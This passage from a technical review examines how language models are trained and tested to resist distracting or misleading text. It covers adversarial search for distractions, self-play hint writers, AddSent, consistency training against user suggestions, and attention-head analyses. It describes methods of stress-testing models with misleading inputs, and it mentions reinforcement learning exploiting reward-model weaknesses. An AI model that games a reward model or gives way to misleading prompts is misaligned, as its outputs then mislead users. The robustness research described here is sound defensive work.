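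The better evidence comes from using the new reward model for its normal purpose, reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also searches for responses with high scores, so it often finds a reward model's weaknesses even when that isn't the goal. Language models trained with the new reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many training steps as those trained with a conventional one, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attack used in training.

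If a tree search for distracting inputs fails on all 300 questions in a random sample, one can be 95% confident that it would succeed on less than about 1% of similar questions. But that limit applies only to the same generator, search method and budget. A different generator might succeed on many of those questions.

Continued success in the search can also be misleading, because the share of broken items among those it keeps grows as the model becomes more robust. A late round might find mostly questions whose right answer has changed, and training on those would make the model worse. The check on answers therefore needs to become stricter with every round.

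Judging the method by its first rounds is also risky. Two rounds were enough for Bukharin and colleagues, but if Wallace and colleagues had stopped after two, they would have concluded that trying to fool a model produced worse training data. Both groups kept the examples from earlier rounds, which should help the model retain what it learned from them. *Seirênes* discards old hints, so if an old weakness returns, the hint writer has to find it again before the model can practice on it.

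### When one side becomes too strong

Self-play works only while both sides sometimes succeed. If the attacks always work, the model never earns a reward and has no successful answers to learn from. If they never work, the attacker has no successful distractions to learn from, and the model learns little more than it would from ordinary training.

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues ran into the first problem. When a model's success rate on an attacked problem is $p$, the chance that at least one of $G$ attempts succeeds is

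$$1-(1-p)^G$$

They sampled 64 attempts per problem. About 47% of these groups of 64 contain at least one success when the success rate is 1%, but only 6% do when it is 0.1%. Sampling more attempts helps, but doubling the chance of getting at least one success always takes more than twice as many attempts.

To solve this, they showed the model both the correct passage and the altered one and asked it for a short correction. They then trained it to write that correction from the altered passage alone. On problems that Qwen3-4B originally solved four times out of four, accuracy after an inserted error was 13.8% before training and 40.5% after self-play alone. Adding corrections written by GPT-5 raised it to 61.4%, while adding the model's own corrections raised it to 98.2%. The model already assigned higher probability to its own corrections than to GPT-5's, so it needed to change less to learn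 them. For mined distractions, the model's correct answer to the clean question could serve as a similar training target.

The attacks in *Seirênes* are much milder. Even the rewritten hints lowered average success by more than five points on only 19% of training steps, so the hints were unlikely to become too hard for the solver. They also remained effective as training continued. In a run about three times as long as the main ones, answers with hints were still less accurate than answers without them, while accuracy on two AIME competitions kept improving.

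### Loss of variety

Rewarding a generator for success encourages it to repeat whatever works. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this in systems where one model invents mathematics problems and another learns to solve them. An earlier system, R-Zero, penalized problems in the same batch for sharing too much wording. During training, its problems increasingly repeated those from earlier rounds or required the same solution with different objects, such as cars and wheels in place of chickens and rabbits. The penalty still fell, making the problems seem more varied, because it compared only wording within a batch. R-Zero's gains leveled off or shrank after about three rounds.

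Li, He and colleagues kept a memory of past problems and penalized new ones for resembling them. They translated each problem into a short program before comparing it with others, so that problems with different stories but the same calculation would count as similar. With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving for five rounds and averaged 52.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero. After three rounds, its lead over R-Zero was only 1.6 points.

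Lack of variety may also explain why Bukharin and colleagues got worse results when they added more than about 1,000 attacks. They suspect that their attacks were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them.

The hints in *Seirênes* may have the same problem. The paper prints ten hints from the trained 4B model, on topics from geometry to coin flipping, and nine appeal to symmetry. The researchers chose these examples, which may not be typical, and trusting symmetry too much is the first mistake the hint writer's prompt suggests. But a model that mostly sees hints of this kind could learn to distrust the word "symmetry" instead of checking the argument.

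The researchers cite the hint writer's high entropy as a sign that it was still exploring different strategies. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next word is, so it can remain high while a model rewords the same bad advice. A better measure would count how often the hints encourage each mistake, just as *R-Diverse* compares calculations instead of stories.

### The cost of searching again

Both methods require about three times as much of the most computationally demanding work. *Seirênes* samples 24 long answers per problem, compared with eight in its standard form of reinforcement learning. Two rounds of reward-model training and the final training of a language model took 672 GPU-hours in total, compared with 224 for the conventional process.

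To save computation, *Seirênes* retires a problem once the model answers it correctly every time, with and without hints. By step 206 it had retired 52% of the 6,853 problems for Qwen3-4B, which saved an estimated 34% of the computation. When the researchers retested the retired problems without hints, the model got 98.9% of the answers right. But the hint writer improves during training, so its hints at step 200 might mislead the model on a problem where its hints at step 50 failed. It would therefore make sense to bring back some retired problems with new hints.

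## Testing whether the gain reaches beyond the benchmark

A fine-tuned model that resists distractions may have learned to judge which text is relevant to a question, or it may have learned to recognize and skip the sentences that one generator tends to write. Either model would do well on a test set that comes from the same program as the training data, so distinguishing them requires tests that differ from that data in a known way.

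### Five tests

Roughly in order of strength, a researcher could use:

1. New questions with the same generator. The questions differ from those in training, but they come from the same benchmarks, and the same program writes the distractions. A gain here shows that the model did not just memorize answers.
2. A new benchmark. The same program adds distractions to questions from a collection that was absent from training. This would catch a model that had learned the habits of one benchmark, such as how often the right option rejects the question's premise.
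3. A held-out distraction type. The added text comes from a different generator or takes a different form, such as a retrieved passage instead of a one-sentence hint.
4. A fresh search. The search starts again with the trained model as its target, so the test contains whatever still misleads that model.
5. Useful added text. Some of the additions help with the question or change its right answer, and the model has to use them.

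A model that passes a harder test won't always pass the easier ones. For example, a fresh search with the old generator may miss a weakness that a new type of distraction would reveal. The test with useful added text comes last because a model could pass all the others by ignoring everything except the question.

Huang and colleagues measured DPO gains of 17 to 49 points using the weakest of these tests. The test questions were new, but they came from the same four benchmarks as the training questions, and the same search produced the distractions for both. The paper reports neither accuracy on questions without distractions after training nor any result on questions from outside those benchmarks.

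They could have run stronger tests with the data they already had, either by training on sentences from one of their five generators and testing on another's, or by training on three benchmarks and testing on the fourth. A fresh search would also have taken few extra resources.

For a fair comparison, the fresh search also has to run against the untrained model, with the same questions, generator and budget. The main result is then the share of questions on which the search succeeds before and after training. For both figures, the model has to answer the inputs found by the search again, to exclude failures that happened by chance, and each input has to be checked to make sure it hasn't changed the question's correct answer.

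### Shortcuts that a weak test would miss

The examples that Huang and colleagues print suggest several rules that a model could learn instead of judging relevance.

The original question is usually a single sentence ending in a question mark, and the distractions are statements placed before or after it. A model could therefore answer the sentence with the question mark and ignore the rest. This would work well on everyday questions about rain or coffee, but would fail on almost any arithmetic word problem because the statements contain the numbers.

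Style is another concern. The generator often produces hedged generalities that open with phrases such as "Some studies suggest" and "Research has indicated". A model that learned to discount text with these openings would resist this generator's distractors, but it would also discount an honest summary of real research.

The third is to reject whichever option the added text favors, which works because the mined sentences always favor a wrong one. On a four-option question, a model that knows nothing about the answer would score 25% by guessing among all the options and 33% by rejecting the favored one first.

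The next table extends this calculation to inputs with useful text, meaning a sentence that establishes the right answer. None of these figures comes from an experiment.

| Rule | Added text favors a wrong option | Added text establishes the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option the text favors | 0% | 100% |
| Reject that option, then guess | 33% | 0% |
| Ignore the text and guess | 25% | 25% |
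| Use the text if it is relevant, otherwise guess | 25% | 100% |

When tested only on distracting text, the model that rejects hints scores higher than the one that judges relevance correctly. The order reverses when the text is useful, because the model that rejects hints then rejects the right answer every time.

The shortcut helps more when the search adds several sentences. If each one favors a wrong option chosen at random, rejecting all the favored options and guessing among the rest scores 44% with two sentences and 59% with three. The shortcut also helps more when a model can already rule out some options. A model left with only the right option and the favored one would improve from 50% to 100%. The high scores after DPO are therefore compatible with this shortcut, although there is no direct evidence that the trained models use it.

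Changing the training data can remove the incentive to reject whichever option the text favors. If the text favors each of the four options equally often, a model that always rejects the favored one is wrong to do so a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among the remaining three. Its expected score is $\tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{3}=25\%$, the same as guessing among all four.

### An early failure to generalize

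Jia and Liang (2017) saw a model learn shortcuts of this kind in one of the earliest experiments on distracting sentences, reported in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. The systems they tested read a Wikipedia paragraph and copied out the words that answered a question about it.

A program called AddSent wrote the distractions. It changed some words of the question, picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one, and combined the two into a statement. From the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" it produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the right answer. The program then tried the remaining sentences, up to five per question, on the system under test and kept the one that lowered its score the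 most. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures how many words the given answer shares with the right one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

Jia and Liang then trained one of these systems, BiDAF, on its usual data plus copies with added sentences. They skipped the crowd workers and the selection to save effort. They also wrote a modified test that put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" where the original program always used "Jeff Dean" for a person.

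| Test paragraphs | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| With AddSent sentences | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| With modified sentences | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training raised the score by 35.6 points on the familiar kind of distracting sentence, recovering almost all of the loss, but by only 4.9 points on the modified kind. Jia and Liang attribute the difference to the system having learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and to reject the usual fake answers. They changed the sentence's position and the fake answers at the same time, so the results don't show which shortcut mattered more. Two further tests, each making only one of these changes, would have shown this.

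This result comes from a small system that predates large language models, and AddSent was unusually easy to recognize because it had one fake answer for each of 26 answer types and always put its sentence in the same place. Sentences from a language model vary much more, so a modern model may find fewer such cues. Still, testing only on AddSent sentences would have made the training look successful.

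The same paper also suggests that reusing old distractions can make a system look more robust than it is. A second program, AddAny, searched for ten-word strings that lowered a system's score, whether or not they made sense. The ensemble version of BiDAF, which combined several copies of the model, scored 80.0 on the original paragraphs, 46.4 with strings found for the single model, and 2.7 with strings found for the ensemble itself. Nobody had trained the ensemble to resist these strings, so its slight difference from the single model was enough to restore much of its score.

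A fine-tuned model also differs from the model that an earlier search targeted, so it may do better on the old distractions without being harder to distract. Defences that look strong on a fixed set of attacks often fail against new attacks designed with the defence in mind. The mismatch between the targeted and tested models had a much smaller effect for AddSent's grammatical sentences, where the ensemble scored 37.4 on sentences targeting the single model and 34.2 on sentences targeting the ensemble. It also cannot explain the DPO results of Huang and colleagues, because their searches never targeted the three models they trained.

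### Training on questions that fooled a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether keeping the inputs on which a model fails produces better training data. The study randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. One group earned a bonus for each question that BERT answered wrongly, another earned a bonus for each question that ELECTRA answered wrongly, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups worked from the same pool of Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions for each passage.

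The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, using only passages on which some questions had fooled BERT. The first set contained the questions that had fooled it. For each passage, the second set contained the same number of questions, chosen at random from all those the same group had written, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third contained the same number from the group that wrote without a model.

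They trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on each training set, then tested the models on three collections of questions that other workers had written to fool models, and on twelve other question sets. Each cell below gives average accuracy on the three adversarial collections, then on the twelve other sets. An answer counts as accurate only if it exactly matches the right answer. The averages are calculated from the paper's individual results.

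| Trained model | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same group | Questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16.9; 23.4 | 19.5; 30.2 | 17.7; 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 32.8; 38.0 | 33.5; 42.6 | 24.3; 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 20.6; 29.5 | 24.0; 34.5 | 20.6; 35.9 |

For RoBERTa, training on questions from workers trying to fool BERT raised accuracy on the adversarial collections by eight or nine points. None of the three models improved on average across the twelve other sets. The clearest exception was DROP, whose questions also come from workers trying to defeat a model. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on DROP after training on the random adversarial questions and 24.4% after training on the standard ones.

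The comparison between the first two columns matters most for mining. The questions that fooled BERT were worse training data than random questions from the same workers, for all three models and on both groups of tests. Adding the 23,100 questions from BERT's original training data didn't change this. With them included, RoBERTa averaged 42.2% on the twelve other sets when trained on the questions that fooled BERT, 47.0% with random questions from the same workers, and 47.7% with standard questions.

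Kaushik and colleagues found that selection had changed the mix of questions. Each validation set had 1,130 questions, of which 148 began with "when" in the standard set but only 50 in the set that fooled BERT. Questions about people also became rarer. A search for distractions can distort the mix similarly by keeping questions on which a model is easy to mislead. Wrong answer keys may also have contributed, since they accumulate among a model's apparent failures and other workers had checked only about a fifth of the questions.

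The study is a limited guide to mined distractions because its workers wrote whole questions, whereas a distraction search only adds text to an existing question. The study also covers a single round of writing, and the benefit in the study by Wallace and colleagues appeared only after several rounds.

### Longer arithmetic problems

Yang and colleagues provide more recent evidence for training on hard examples, using graph-based arithmetic problems. They trained copies of a small model with different amounts of distraction and also tested them on problems that need 16 to 22 reasoning steps, while the training problems needed at most 15. They call these longer problems out-of-distribution, but the kind of distraction is the same, so under the five tests they count as new questions from the same generator.

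| Distractions in training | Longer problems without distractions | Longer problems with distractions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Light | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Medium | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Heavy | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Mixture of the three levels | 15.6% | 15.3% |

These figures are the share of solutions in which every step was correct. Training with heavy distractions helped a little even on longer problems that contained no distractions. On those problems, training with light distractions cut accuracy by about half compared with training without distractions, although it had helped on problems of familiar length.

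But the longer problems are a weak test of distraction. Yang and colleagues limited the total size of each graph, so a longer solution leaves less room for irrelevant quantities. For the model trained on clean problems, distractions lowered accuracy by 46 points on familiar lengths and by only four points on longer ones. Accuracy in the last column therefore depends mostly on whether the model can do a long calculation.

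A second comparison is more directly about distraction. On familiar lengths, the model trained with light distractions scored 67.2% with light distractions and 60.6% with heavy ones. The model trained with heavy distractions scored 78.4% and 76.3%, respectively. Training with light distractions thus kept most of its benefit when the number of distractions increased, but training with heavy distractions worked better at both levels.

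Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of distractions matters more than their variety, because the mixture did worse than heavy distractions alone. But the mixture varied only the number of irrelevant quantities. Every problem used the same templates to state them, so we still don't know whether several different types of distraction would help.

### Held-out biases

The best evidence for transfer to new types of misleading text comes from an experiment on an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues first had the model answer questions normally, with its reasoning written out. They then added a user's suggestion that a particular option might be right, and used SFT to train the model to give its original response to the altered prompt, so they didn't need an answer key.

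They chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct. They said they wanted to make the model's reasoning unrelated to the suggestion. If the suggestion had always been wrong, the model could have learned to argue against it.

They trained on this one kind of suggestion and tested on eight other influences, using question sets also absent from training. As a control, they trained another copy on the model's own responses to unaltered questions. Most rows of the next table show how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt pushed it toward that answer. The rows for "Are you sure?" and response order show how often the model changed its answer.

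| Influence in the test prompt | Before training | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model has to explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Earlier example gives the wrong answer to the same question | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
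| Black square marks the right answers in earlier examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcomes of earlier bets suggest the wrong rule for judging a bet | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |

On average, the eight held-out influences weakened by 37%, compared with 12% in the control. Only one of the eight, the irrelevant fact, fits the definition of a distraction used in the other experiments. An example is the statement that an option's first character is L and that L is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. The effect of the irrelevant fact fell from 14 points to 6, and the control accounts for only two of those eight points.

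The argument for a wrong answer resembles mined distractions more closely, since the tree search also prompts for text that makes a wrong option seem reasonable. Training barely helped against this argument. Chua and colleagues suggest that it leads the model to copy flawed reasoning steps, whereas most of the other influences only draw the model toward an option. If that is right, training a model to ignore simple hints will do little against persuasive text. Training on persuasive text might still help with simple hints, but the experiment did not test this.

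More varied training data produced a larger gain on held-out influences. The main version used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, added a negated form and varied the suggestion's place in the prompt. Its average reduction on held-out influences was 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording. This supports varying the generator's prompts as well as looking for its most harmful output.

In the tests, the influence always pointed to a wrong answer, so the tests can't distinguish a model that weighs a user's suggestion sensibly from one that ignores every suggestion. The training target was the response to the prompt without the suggestion, even when the suggestion was right, which might encourage the model to ignore suggestions.

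Later evidence on transfer is also mixed. Training with the hints in *Seirênes* helped against other distractions much more on MMLU than on OpenbookQA. Huynh and colleagues' image models improved on benchmarks outside their training data.

### One weakness or many

Training on one type of distraction could protect against others if all distractions exploit the same mechanism inside the model. Two studies of attention heads support different conclusions about whether they do.

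Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a language model raises the probability of almost any word that has already appeared in its context, an effect they call contextual entrainment. It occurs even when the context is one random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes. The repeated word typically becomes ten to a hundred times more probable, though from a very low level. False statements strengthen the effect.

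They then looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B. For each type of fact, they trained a mask to switch off as few heads as possible while widening the gap between the right answer and the distracting word. For capital cities, the mask switched off 36 of 1,024 heads. Without any context, the distracting word ranked about 1,757th on average among possible next words. An added sentence moved it up to about 38th, and switching off the 36 heads moved it back down to about 1,290th.

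Different types of fact required different sets of attention heads, ranging from 30 heads for the languages of countries to 110 for the makers of products. Niu and colleagues conclude that these heads are specific to a task. If so, a model that learned to resist distractions in questions about capitals might be little better at resisting them in questions about products.

Kukreja and colleagues looked for a different effect. Their "intrusion heads" attend to irrelevant text while contributing less to the right answer. They ranked the heads separately on six tasks, including factual recall, arithmetic, medical questions and questions that combine documents. In each of four models, at least nine of the top ten heads for every task were also in the top ten for factual recall, which looks much more like one shared weakness.

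The two results are compatible because the effects are different. In intrusion heads, the irrelevant text does promote its own words, but the right answer loses support mainly because the heads take less from the question. Any irrelevant text could cause that loss, whereas which word gains from entrainment depends on what the text contains. None of the top twenty intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B is among the 36 heads for capital cities. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would also have no heads in common about half the time, so this shows only that the sets are not closely related.

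The ranking method may also partly explain the agreement across tasks. Seventeen of the top twenty intrusion heads in this model are in the last third of its layers, where a head's output affects the final answer most directly. A few heads could rank highly on every task because they have a strong direct influence on the answer. Blocking these heads recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, so they matter, but a substantial part of the weakness must come from something else.

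Both studies measured how mostly neutral text affects the next word, and neither covers mined distractions in a model that reasons at length. A sentence that supports a wrong option can also mislead a model by giving it a plausible argument, which the model may then develop over many steps. The weak transfer to arguments in the consistency experiment suggests that misleading arguments are at least partly a separate problem.

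Fine-tuning can also change which heads are involved. Kukreja and colleagues compared the top ten intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, looking only at later layers and excluding heads that also read useful text. Six heads appeared in both lists, so ordinary instruction tuning changed the list more than switching tasks did. The new heads are not necessarily a new weakness, but a map of the original model may be inaccurate after training, which is another reason to search again.

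A more direct test would compare the heads before and after DPO on distractions. If training repaired a shared mechanism, the intrusion heads should keep supporting the right answer under distraction types absent from training. If training taught the model to recognize one generator's sentences, the heads should support the right answer only for those sentences.

### Adding useful text

Text that doesn't contain the answer can still help a model find it. When Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its leading continuations included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about the main language of Russia before it, the model preferred "Spanish". The added sentence doesn't mention Argentina, but it makes clear that the user wants the name of a language. A model trained to disregard such text would lose this benefit.

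Kukreja and colleagues show that a defence can seem very effective when tested only on distracting text, even if it also weakens the effect of useful text. In one experiment, they replaced the output of all attention heads in a model's middle layers with the output those heads produced without any added text. This restored 41% to 90% of the support that the right answer had lost to irrelevant text, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a sentence that stated the answer.

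The more selective method, which blocks only the intrusion heads from reading the added text, preserved nearly all of the benefit when the useful sentence appeared alone. But when a prompt contained both an irrelevant sentence and a useful one, blocking the heads from reading all the added text made the right answer less likely in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Restricting the block to the irrelevant sentence avoids cutting off useful text, but someone has to mark that sentence in advance.

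A fine-tuned model should be tested on the same combinations: each question with a distraction, with a useful sentence, and with both. The prompt with both is closest to ordinary use, where retrieved documents and long conversations mix relevant and irrelevant material without labels.
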